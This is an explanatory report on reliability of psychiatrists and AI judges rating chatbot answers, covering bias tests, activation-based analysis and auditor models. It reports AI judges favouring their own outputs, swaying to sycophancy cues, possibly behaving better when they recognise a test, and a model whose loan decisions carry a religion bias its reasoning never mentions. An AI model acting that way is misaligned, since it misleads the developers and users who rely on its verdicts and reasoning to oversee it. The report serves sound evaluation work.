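The psychiatrists disagreed most about dangerous subjects. Their scores differed from the three-person mean by an average of 0.60 points for answers about suicide and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. Seven of the ten most divisive answers concerned suicide or self-harm. The paper's abstract puts these two subjects first, although answers about hallucinations were slightly more divisive than those about suicide (0.602 against 0.598). Still, the psychiatrists disagreed substantially about every subject, since the difference between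 suicide and ADHD is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

### Three outlooks

Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist after the scoring. Rater A put safety first, asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed answers that avoided active harm, even if they did little to help. Rater B cared most about engagement, because a safe but cold answer might make a user close the chat and never try again. Rater C stressed cultural and social context. A chatbot can't know how isolated a user is or what help they can reach, so Rater C wanted it to state its limits explicitly.

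Rater C wanted chatbots to remind users that they are AIs, while Rater A didn't require it. Their scores fit these views. Rater A gave 170 answers a 4 for boundaries, and Rater C gave 163 of those answers a 2.

### Principle or error?

The interviews make it believable that the psychiatrists disagreed about boundaries on principle, but people who have to explain their scores afterwards can usually find a reason for them. Each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, so nobody knows how often they would have repeated their own scores. With one person per outlook, the study can't separate the effect of an outlook from that of a personal habit, such as avoiding the top of the scale. The large number of answers makes the estimates precise for these three people, but doesn't show how other psychiatrists would have scored the same answers.

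Some of the scores look like ordinary rating errors. Rater B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, while Rater A's correlated at 0.40 on the same answers. This resembles the halo effect in managers' ratings. The psychiatrists also agreed no more on correctness than on empathy. If they differed only in their values, they should have agreed more about whether an answer matched the clinical evidence.

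The boundaries scale may have caused some of the disagreement. A score of 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role, while a 2 describes an answer that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. An answer that recommends help, doesn't overstep and says nothing about being an AI fits neither description. Raters A and C may have filled this gap in different ways, and clearer wording could have settled which score to give without changing anyone's principles.

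Jafari and colleagues also argue that Rater C's outlook was consistent, because Rater C saw the answers as both more harmful and less helpful than the other raters did. But on their own scale, Rater C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 mean that Rater C considered the answers less harmful than the other two did.

A narrow range of scores could explain part of the low ICCs, because an ICC also depends on how much the answers really differ in quality. If disagreement contributes a variance of 0.3 and quality a variance of 0.1, the ICC is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 0.25. If quality contributes 0.9 instead, the same disagreement gives an ICC of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* cites a suggestion to use at least 30 varied items and three raters. The psychiatrists' study meets both numbers, but its answers may not have varied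 enough, since most scores for harm were near the top of the scale. Adding some deliberately bad answers would have shown whether the psychiatrists could at least agree on those. However, a narrow range can't explain the 1.69-point gap.

The negative alpha for boundaries is also less dramatic than it looks. Jafari and colleagues interpret it to mean that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low. A constant gap between raters is enough to produce a negative value. Suppose two psychiatrists give every answer a 4 and the third gives every answer a 2. Two-thirds of the pairs of scores for the same answer then differ, compared with four-ninths of pairs drawn at random from all the scores:

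alpha = 1 − (2/3) / (4/9) = −0.5

Yet these three never disagree about which answer is better. They differ in how severely they score, which exam boards can correct for statistically. That correction would recover little from Rater C's real scores for boundaries, because 92% of them were 2s, which barely distinguishes one answer from another.

Jafari and colleagues warn that reward models trained on such ratings would learn the raters' idiosyncrasies. This worry is reasonable for scores but harder to judge for preference labels, because a labeler's severity cancels out when they compare two answers, and the psychiatrists did not compare pairs.

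### Clinicians who agreed more

Other experts have agreed more closely on some qualities. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 examples of emotional support from AI. Their kappa was 0.80 for how much an answer soothed the user but only 0.40 for how much it endorsed what the user had said, the quality most relevant to sycophancy. With so few examples, the second kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

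Two rounds of ratings at the mental healthcare company Spring Health suggest that preparing raters can help them agree, even when the subject is suicide. In the first round, described in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025), 15 clinicians with limited training rated simulated conversations between chatbots and users, some of whom were at risk of suicide. When two clinicians rated the same conversation, they disagreed 57% of the time. In the second round, described in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six trained and calibrated clinicians rated 90 conversations. Alpha was 0.77, and pairs of clinicians disagreed 17% of the time.

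The researchers gave feedback after every 30 conversations, but alpha was already 0.81 for the first 30, so the feedback can't have produced the high agreement. The initial training might have, but so might the revised rubric, the 30-item form with instructions, or the fact that all six clinicians worked for the same company. In the most common kind of remaining disagreement, one clinician saw best practice where another saw a high potential for harm.

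The new rubric also settled the question that had divided Raters A and C: a chatbot that fails to disclose that it is an AI is rated "suboptimal", with low potential for harm. Clinicians could apply that rule whether or not they agreed with it. As with frame-of-reference training for managers, high agreement then shows that raters have learned the standard, but not that the standard is right. This is the best argument for Jafari and colleagues' caution about longer calibration, which they fear would measure conformity instead of independent judgment. But they are inconsistent about whether it would work. In their limitations section, they say more calibration might address the differences, but in their conclusion they rule that out.

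*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed a much larger set of ratings: 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met specific criteria. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, but the identity of the physician accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so few of them can have been consistently much stricter or more lenient than the rest. Differences in outlook that affected only certain cases could still matter, because this analysis would count them as part of the unexplained variation.

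In HealthBench, missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Rater B described the same problem in the interviews. The right answer depends on the patient, and two raters may imagine different patients. They could then disagree even if neither made an error and both held the same values. Adding the user's age, history and access to care to the prompt might reduce this disagreement, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in HealthBench.

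### When no standard is agreed

An auditor should therefore start by clarifying the scales, adding missing context and repeating some items. If raters still disagree for reasons they can defend, the disputed question has no gold labels. An auditor can handle this in three ways.

Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical framework before they start. This takes little effort, but a label such as "safety first" can mislead. Rater A, the safety-first rater, gave the highest scores overall, though many people would expect such a rater to be strict. Developers should publish each rater's scores on a shared set of answers along with the stated framework.

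Developers should keep each psychiatrist's ratings separate. If Rater A gives an answer a 4 for boundaries and Rater C gives it a 2, the average is 3. On their scale, a 3 means the answer has a partial disclaimer but is still mildly over-directive, which neither psychiatrist judged it to be. Separate ratings preserve both views and allow methods such as jury learning. They also show which answers are disputed, so the developer can send those for further human review.

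A majority vote can also favor one rater's opinion. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians and the paper's author labeled 50 medical answers. The author agreed closely with one clinician (kappa of 0.88), but the two clinicians agreed only moderately with each other (0.47). The majority verdict therefore mostly followed the author's opinion, so the author treats it as secondary.

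One way to handle the disagreement is to have someone with authority choose, since a chatbot can give a user only one answer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 clinicians. Those who scored answers as desirable or undesirable agreed 71% to 77% of the time, which would be a kappa of about 0.4 to 0.5 if the two verdicts were equally common. OpenAI still measured its models against a single standard, set out in its own guides to desired behavior, which it reviewed with outside experts.

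A company can test labelers against a written standard, and outsiders can criticize the standard if it is published. The choice of standard also affects which users bear the risk. Constant reminders that a chatbot isn't a professional could drive away people who have no other support, but without reminders, others could rely on the chatbot too much. A crisis line might reasonably use a different standard from the one used for a general chatbot, and patients may have views that psychiatrists don't share.

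A developer can hardly avoid choosing a rating rule for training, but it can record who chose the rule and keep the dissenting ratings. The audit then tests whether labelers follow that rule. A labeler who fails may disagree with the rule, so the developer shouldn't report the failure as bias.

### Is the user's account reliable?

Even raters who agree perfectly may all take a user's story at face value. In *When AI Colludes*, a viewpoint article in *JMIR Mental Health*, Tahseen (2026) compares this to what psychiatrists call collusion, which means accepting an unreliable account uncritically. A patient facing detention may play down symptoms, and one who wants a controlled drug may exaggerate distress. A psychiatrist can compare the account with observed behavior or ask relatives, but a labeler usually sees only the text and may reward an answer that accepts a delusion as fact.

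Tahseen argues that developers of systems relevant to mental health should assess the clinical reliability of their preference data by checking whether the labels carry biases that clinicians know make self-reports unreliable.

The article reports no experiment, and Tahseen acknowledges that nobody knows whether involving clinicians would make models safer. Its most useful contribution is a testable plan. Clinicians would write rules for when a labeler should prefer an answer that challenges the user, with particular attention to psychosis, mania and crises. Researchers would publish the rules, measure how consistently raters apply them to held-out examples, and compare the model's behavior before and after training on the new labels.

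That comparison would also need a second model trained on the same number of ordinary labels, because any additional training might change a model's behavior. The clinicians who write the rules could disagree about how firmly a chatbot should challenge someone in distress, much as Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists disagreed about disclaimers. They would have to settle that before labeling starts, and Tahseen wants people with experience of mental illness to have a say.

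## Bias tests for AI judges

AI judges are easier to test than human raters. Checking whether the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study would repeat their own scores would have taken hours, and they might have remembered their earlier ones. A developer can send an AI judge the same comparison a hundred times, with no record of its earlier verdicts, or change a single detail and see whether the verdict changes.

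In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described three biases in AI judges. The judges favored some answers because of their position, some because of their length, and some because the judges had written them themselves. Researchers still test for all three biases.

### How the tests work

To test for position bias, an auditor swaps the order of the two answers and checks whether the judge now picks the other answer. Suppose this happens with 20 of 100 pairs, and the judge picked whichever answer came first in 18 of them and whichever came second in two. The first position then wins 116 of the 200 verdicts, or 58%, so the position bias is 0.08 (0.58 − 0.50). If the 20 pairs had split evenly, the position bias would be zero, although the judge would still have contradicted itself on a fifth of the pairs.

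Some flips are noise, since a judge may also change its mind when it gets an identical prompt. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore sent every original prompt twice and calculated:

excess = share of verdicts that change after the alteration − share that change on a plain repeat

If 12% of verdicts change when the two answers swap places and 9% change on a rerun without a swap, the order accounts for about 3 points. A flip rate well above 50% shows that the order is determining verdicts even without this correction, because a judge that chose at random would flip on only half of the pairs.

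To test for verbosity bias, the auditor adds filler to one answer in a pair, as in the earlier example about exercise. The auditor needs to pad the better answer in some pairs and the worse answer in others, because a bias toward padding causes mistakes only when the worse answer is padded, and a bias against padding only when the better one is. An auditor who padded only the worse answers would miss a bias against padding, and might even mistake it for good judgment. Some researchers instead check whether verdicts correlate with the length of ordinary answers. This takes less work, but the results are harder to interpret because longer answers are sometimes better.

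Testing for self-preference requires an outside measure of quality. If a judge picks its own answer over a rival's 80% of the time and independent raters do the same, its preference is justified. If the raters prefer that answer only 60% of the time, the judge picks it 20 percentage points too often. Without independent ratings, an auditor would tend to wrongly flag the models that write the best answers as biased. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines self-preference as a judge scoring its own texts higher than others' when human annotators consider them equally good.

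### 21 judges on three benchmarks

The largest set of such tests comes from Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. In March and April 2026 they tested 21 judges from nine providers, in 118 runs that produced about 541,000 judgments. They used three benchmarks:

- MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons of open-ended answers that human experts had also judged
- JudgeBench, with 350 pairs labeled by which answer is objectively correct
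- RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer

These are the results for five of the newest judges, then two older or smaller ones. Test-retest reliability is Krippendorff's alpha across a judge's repeated verdicts on the same pairs.

| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Test-retest reliability, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
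| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 3.5% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 3.8% | 0.004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 4.1% | 0.015 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 8.8% | 0.094 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 11.4% | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 12.2% | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 18.9% | 0.192 |

On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with the human experts 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's kappa was 33 to 41 points below its raw agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third, but at that rate the judge with 85% agreement would have a kappa of 0.78 rather than the reported 0.48.

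Ties probably explain much of the difference. The raw figure leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. Suppose the experts call 20 of 100 pairs a tie and the judge never does. If the judge matches the experts on 85% of the other 80 pairs, it matches them on 68 of all 100. The experts' choices and the judge's are each split evenly between the two answers, so luck alone would produce 40% agreement:

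kappa = (0.68 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.47

If ties were left out of both figures, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.70, so chance would account for 15 points of the fall and ties for the other 23. RewardBench, which has no ties, supports this. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with its labels 94% of the time and had a kappa of 0.88, almost exactly what a correction for chance alone would give. Kappa is still the better figure to report, but a developer who makes the judge pick a winner every time has less reason to worry about the low values on MT-Bench.

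MT-Bench also barely separates good judges from poor ones. Three generations of OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4) had kappas of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench, but 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. A company that screened judges with MT-Bench alone could therefore choose one that is bad at recognizing correct answers.

The two judges with the highest test-retest reliability, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also had the strongest position bias. High reliability doesn't rule out bias, since a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020 but flipped on 18% of pairs. It was also among the least consistent judges when the same comparison was repeated, so much of its flipping was probably noise, which extra repeats would reduce.

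The exact position bias figures are hard to interpret. By the paper's definition, Qwen 3 8B's value of 0.192 could mean that one position won 69% of the time. But a judge that flips on 18.9% of pairs can give one position at most about 59% of the wins. Ties or a different formula may explain the mismatch. The flip rates are easier to interpret and also show large differences between judges.

Harder questions usually made the order matter more. The average flip rate rose from 10% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, where Qwen 3 8B's reached 37%. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved, flipping on about 2% of the JudgeBench pairs.

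To test for verbosity bias, Norman and colleagues correlated each judge's verdicts with differences in answer length. The highest correlation among the 21 judges was 0.010. That is surprisingly low, because chance alone typically produces a correlation of around 0.02 with this many comparisons, and longer answers might be expected to be at least slightly better or worse on average. The result is weak evidence that the judges ignore padding, because the researchers didn't add padding to any answers.

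One recommendation is that developers report kappa, test both orders of the answers, repeat each comparison at least three times and use at least two different kinds of benchmark. A judge with a test-retest reliability above 0.95 should also have a position bias below 0.10. These are sensible minimum checks, but they don't test for self-preference.

### Padding, tone and citations

Lukassen and colleagues tested newer judges in October 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They took pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, then altered one of the answers or the instructions. They called a judge biased on a test only if they could be confident that the alteration changed over five more verdicts per 100 than rerunning the judge without the alteration would.

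Position bias had almost disappeared in the five 2026 judges. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6% of their verdicts beyond chance, compared with 21% and 37% for two older OpenAI models. But all five were biased against padding. When the better answer contained filler, they too often picked the worse one, although the prompt told them to ignore length. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the older models, had favored padded answers.

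This is consistent with the low correlations that Norman and colleagues found. A judge can penalize filler and reward useful detail, and the two effects may cancel out across ordinary answers. It is also debatable whether penalizing filler is a bias, since padding makes an answer less clear, and clarity was one of the qualities that made the better answers better. Before running this test, an auditor has to decide how much to lower an answer's score for padding.

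Emotional tone was a bigger problem. The researchers tested the judges on answers that a language model had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. Averaged over the padding and tone tests, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy fell from 94% to 77%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 97% to 84%. Fake citations also made judges less likely to choose the better answer.

Some of these "errors" may be good judgment. The citations were invented, and some were implausible, so a judge had reason to distrust them. Certain emotional rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict while others changed almost none, which suggests some rewrites may have made the answer worse as well as changing its tone. Human raters would have to compare the original and altered answers to check this.

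### Do judges favor their own answers?

The clearest tests of self-preference use questions with answers that a computer can check. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on math, factual questions and programming. Stronger models favored themselves more, mostly because they were right. On math problems where only one of the two solutions was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the times it chose its own.

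When its own solution was wrong and the other was correct, though, the model still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model was seldom wrong. Suppose its answer is correct in 95 of 100 pairs, and it picks its own answer in 94 of those and in four of the other five. It is then right in 96% of the cases where it picks its own answer, but it still picks that answer in 80% of the pairs where it is wrong. An auditor who looked only at overall accuracy would miss this bias.

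It might not be self-preference, however. A judge that can't solve a problem may also fail to notice a mistake in somebody else's solution. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

self-preference = probability of picking its own wrong answer − probability of picking another model's wrong answer

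On the same set of math problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54% chance of winning on average. This is lower than 86% partly because the researchers used the judge's probabilities instead of its final verdicts. It gave other models' wrong answers about 34%, which leaves 20 points of self-preference, but that estimate rests on only 20 questions. Across reruns of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in total, this correction left only 10.4% of the self-preference that the original method measured, and half of the experiments lost statistical significance.

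Some self-preference remained, especially in larger Qwen models, but most of what earlier studies had reported as self-preference was incompetence. Hiding who wrote an answer might reduce self-preference, but it wouldn't help a judge that can't do the math. Chen and colleagues found that judges favored their own mistakes less if they reasoned at length before the verdict. Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results from step-by-step reasoning, and some Qwen models favored themselves more when they used it.

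A judge may also favor relatives. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open models. No judge saw its own answers, only those of a smaller or larger model from its family and from the other families. A natural way to measure favoritism is to compare how a judge treats its own family and how it treats the rest. By that measure Qwen looked heavily biased and Yi not at all, because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. So the researchers compared how different judges treated the same answers:

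| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 |

All four judges moderately favored answers from their own model family, and accounting for human verdicts on a sample of the pairs didn't weaken the effect. Familiarity may partly explain it. On average, judges found each word or word fragment in their own family's answers about twice as predictable as in other answers, and accounting for this reduced the effect by 61%. The judges were also very sensitive to the order of the answers, and swapping it flipped their verdicts on 55% of pairs, more than if they had tossed coins.

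More recent models may have less self-preference when they don't know who wrote an answer. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested ten, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model repeatedly picked 20 ideas for a story from a list of 200, and all ten models scored the selections from 1 to 7. GPT-5.5 scored its own selections 0.86 points higher than those of the other models. But once the researchers took account of each selection's general quality and each judge's severity, there was no sign of self-preference on the average score. (This excludes two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.)

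The researchers then told the judges which model had made each selection, sometimes falsely. Calling a selection "your own" instead of another model's raised its score by 0.43 points on average, whether or not the label was true. In a follow-up with research proposals, the label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Developers can avoid this bias by removing such labels. The main experiment can't rule out that judges prefer their own writing style, because the models only picked from a list and wrote nothing for the judges to recognize.

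Self-preference has to be tested for each judge and task. On HealthBench, a set of health questions with detailed scoring criteria, a small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points, while the Llama models showed no strong self-preference, according to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

A basic check for bias in an AI judge takes little effort. Before its study of political neutrality, *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested three candidate judges by comparing each one's scores for its own texts with the average of the other two judges' scores. Gemini rated its own texts 0.45 percentage points lower than the others did, so it wasn't inflating its results. The trial also showed that another candidate's scores for refusals ran opposite to those of both other judges. This check assumes that the other judges are sound. *Beyond the Surface* (2025),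 which also used AI models as the outside standard, acknowledges that biases toward authority or tone could still have affected its results.

### Looking inside the judge

All these tests examine verdicts. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, also examined what happens inside the model. As a language model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which determine what it writes next. The researchers recorded these in three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They worked in four steps:

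1. The judge scored an answer from 1 to 10, then scored it again with a cue that shouldn't matter, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found it unhelpful.
2. The researchers selected cases in which the cue had clearly changed the score.
3. They compared the activations with and without the cue. The typical difference between them is the "bias direction" for that cue.
4. They added this direction to the activations for an ordinary answer, or subtracted it from those for an answer with the cue, and let the judge finish scoring.

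The last step amounts to:

new activations = original activations + strength × bias direction

The test used seven kinds of cue, including claims about who wrote the answer, added citations and changes of tone. Negative cues had much more effect than positive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, an unfavorable reviewer note lowered scores by 1.56 points on average, while a note saying that 92% had found the answer helpful didn't raise them.

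Xu and colleagues changed the model's activations for three of the negative cues. Adding a cue's direction lowered the scores of ordinary answers as if the cue were there, and subtracting it brought the scores of answers with the cue almost back to normal. Random changes of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect, so the result wasn't due to disturbing the model in general. Using the direction for a different cue had an intermediate effect, which suggests that the biases partly overlap.

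The activations also helped predict which answers would lose points because of a cue. On three benchmarks that the researchers hadn't used to find the directions, a simple formula ranked an affected case above an unaffected one 82% of the time. A language model given only the text did so about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Inspecting a judge model's activations examines the judge more directly than a swap test does. Like a therapist's personal therapy, it looks for the source of a bias instead of waiting for the bias to affect the work. Unlike therapy, which a trainee can keep superficial, it doesn't depend on what the judge reports about itself, because anyone with access to the model can inspect its activations.

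Unlike a therapist, who may discover a blind spot that nobody suspected, Xu and colleagues could find only the biases for which they had already written cues, and they used the judge's scores to find them. Their experiment shows that changing the direction is enough to change the scores, but they acknowledge it doesn't show that the bias normally works only through that direction. They chose the strength of each change to get the largest effect that left the judge's output usable, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how strongly the direction influences everyday verdicts.

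The study didn't cover position bias or self-preference. For position bias, *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) used a judge's activations with the answers in one order to predict whether its verdict would flip if they were swapped. These predictions worked better than ones based on other information for all four judges tested. But swapping the answers tests this directly with only one more request, and outsiders can't read the activations of most commercial models.

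### Why AI judges are easier to test than people

An auditor can run far more tests on an AI judge than on a person. Lukassen and colleagues sent 15,195 prompts to each judge, which at the prices they list cost about $39 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $111 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. With 2,000 pairs, an auditor can measure a flip rate of 5% to within about one percentage point. By contrast, a trial of personal therapy would need about 230 therapists to detect a realistic effect.

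An auditor can also give an AI judge two versions of a prompt that differ in only one cue, with nothing carried over between them. A human labeler who sees a pair twice may remember the first choice or guess the purpose of the test. Any difference between the AI judge's two responses beyond ordinary noise must come from the cue.

A developer can run many identical copies of an AI judge and test one while the others work. The result applies to every copy, whereas testing one human labeler reveals little about the next.

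Identical copies also make an undetected bias more harmful. The strained labelers in the earlier example shifted the overall preference by only 3 points because they supplied a fifth of the labels. If a single AI judge with the same leaning supplied every label, the shift would be the full 15 points. Testing before use is therefore more important for an AI judge than for any one person in a large team.

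### Why a judge that passes may still be biased

A judge can pass every test and still have a bias that nobody tested for. Norman and colleagues' results would not show that a judge gives lower scores to answers with an angry tone or higher scores to answers labeled as its own. The list of known biases has grown since 2023 and is probably incomplete.

Results may not carry over to another task either. GPT-oss 120B flipped on only 5% of the MT-Bench pairs in Norman and colleagues' study. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that it flipped on 24% when comparing summaries, and that another model flipped on 53%. The judges in that paper couldn't call close cases a tie, which may have caused more flips. Claude Haiku 4.5 had little position bias on MT-Bench (0.041). On a different set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) identified 908 comparisons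 in which Haiku's verdict depended on the order. Haiku favored the second position both times in 794 of them, and the first position both times in only one.

Small changes to the set-up can matter as well. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the newer models' built-in reasoning to make the comparison fair, so a developer who leaves it on is using a judge that Norman's team didn't test. In *Who judges the judges?*, a small study with 49 test cases, Dussert (2026) found that reordering the questions on a checklist reduced one judge's agreement with the correct answers by up to 25 percentage points. The judges were small models that run on a laptop, and larger ones may be more consistent.

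An AI judge might also recognize that it is being tested and do better than it does on ordinary comparisons. Benchmarks such as MT-Bench have been public for years, so models may have seen the questions, or even the preferred answers, during training. The test prompts may also look unlike the judge's normal work.

Exam boards deal with this by hiding test scripts among the ordinary ones. For position bias, an AI developer can do better by taking a random sample of the judge's real comparisons and sending them again with the answers in the opposite order. These prompts look like any others, cover the task the judge does in practice, and need no gold labels. The developer can test the effect of padding in the same way if a person checks that the added text is filler. For self-preference, the developer would still need independent ratings of a sample of the answers.

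## Second models, panels and human checks on AI judges

Developers can rarely remove a bias they find in an AI judge, so most remedies work around it. Another model can check each verdict, several judges can vote, or people can check a sample of the verdicts and use what they find to correct the totals.

### Letting a second model decide

People notice bias in others more readily than in themselves. The psychologist Emily Pronin and her colleagues named this the bias blind spot in 2002. In a sample of more than 600 Americans, over 85% thought they were less biased than the average American, and only one person thought they were more biased. If AI judges have a similar weakness, a second model might catch biases that the first one misses.

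Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found something similar in 14 open language models. Each model saw the same error in two places. In one version, a user's message claimed that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the claim stood at the start of the model's own answer, and the model had to continue from there. Tsui defined:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

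Suppose a model reaches the right answer after 80% of users' errors but only 28% of its own. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.28 / 0.80, or 65%, which is about the average Tsui found. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models could often correct their own errors but didn't without that prompt.

Tsui had planted these errors, though. When Tsui showed the models their own real mistakes as somebody else's, they caught only 4% to 11%. Showing a judge its own verdict under another name would therefore fix few real mistakes.

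Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, used a different model as the auditor:

1. The first judge, Qwen2.5-72B, answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a misleading cue.
2. A second model gets the same question and cue, along with Qwen's reasoning and answer.
3. The second model gives the final answer. Nobody tells it to look for bias.

The bandwagon cue claimed that 87% of respondents had chosen a certain wrong option, and the authority cue that leading professors had. The distraction cue added an irrelevant paragraph, and the sycophancy cue gave the user's own opinion. The researchers tested each cue on 200 questions about math, chemistry, history and psychology. These are the percentages of correct final answers:

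| Auditor | Bandwagon | Authority | Distraction | Sycophancy | Average | Auditor's average without Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen alone) | 83.0 | 66.5 | 95.5 | 65.5 | 77.6 | – |
| GPT-4o | 88.7 | 82.8 | 94.0 | 64.0 | 82.4 | 78.0 |
| GLM-5 | 57.5 | 71.5 | 93.0 | 89.0 | 77.8 | 77.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 90.5 | 82.5 | 76.9 | 84.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5 | 58.5 | 79.0 | 69.0 | 62.0 | 71.0 |
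| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 60.5 | 88.6 |

Only seven of the 20 combinations of auditor and cue beat Qwen alone, and every auditor lowered accuracy on the distraction questions. An auditor has to overturn wrong answers without overturning many right ones. If a judge is right 90% of the time, and an auditor corrects half of its wrong answers but overturns 5% of its right ones, the error rate falls only from 10% to 9.5%.

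Kimi was the most accurate model on its own but the worst auditor. When it audited Qwen's answers to the bandwagon questions, accuracy fell from 83% to 40%, so it must have replaced about half of Qwen's correct answers with wrong ones. The published instructions may explain part of this drop, because they ask the auditor to reply "A or B" even though some of the questions have at least eight options. If Wang and colleagues used those instructions unchanged, some models may have taken them too literally and chosen only A or B.

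Because no auditor was best for every cue, the researchers used half of the questions to choose an auditor for each cue. They chose GPT-4o for bandwagon, authority and distraction, and GLM-5 for sycophancy. On the other half, this selection got 88.4% right, compared with 82.4% with GPT-4o as the auditor for every cue and 80.5% for Qwen alone. But Kimi alone averaged 88.6% on the full set. A developer free to use any of these models could have got about the same accuracy from Kimi alone, without having to know which cue each question contained.

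Longer chains were no better. With six models in a row, accuracy on the bandwagon questions fell to 39.0%. Reversing the order of the models raised it to 83.5%, about what Qwen achieved alone.

Wang and colleagues also tried pairs of answers with a recorded preference, which is closer to a judge's usual work. When the user endorsed the worse answer, Qwen picked the better one only 25.5% of the time. With GPT-4o as the auditor, this rose to 53.0%, which is close to chance, while GPT-4o alone reached 58.5%.

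The bias blind spot inspired this research, but the experiments don't test it, because no model audited its own reasoning. In the same-family comparison, the large Qwen audited a much smaller Qwen, so the first judge was different too. On the sycophancy questions, the small model got 82.0% right alone and 72.5% after the large one audited it.

An auditor that reads a judge's reasoning can also miss a bias that the reasoning never mentions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such biases in seven models that decided on job applications, loans and university admissions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified the applicant as a member of a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where that sentence changed the decision. In two applications with identical finances, it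 treated the same level of debt as an obstacle in one and as acceptable in the other.

Arcuschin and colleagues found these biases by having a language model read sample applications and suggest features that might affect decisions. Software then added or removed each feature and checked whether the decisions changed. A developer could use the same method on an AI judge to find biases nobody had thought to test for, although it would test only the features the language model suggested.

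### Replacing the judge

If another model is more accurate, the developer could switch to it. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared upgrading to larger versions of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, with upgrading to successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7.

A larger or newer judge is not reliably a better one. The largest Qwen3 was much more accurate than the smallest on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky answer pairs (68% against 46%), but the two were almost equal on PandaLM, a broader set (77% and 78%). On a set of technical answers, the largest did slightly worse, though that could be chance. Neighboring MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points on any of the three sets, and none of those differences was statistically significant.

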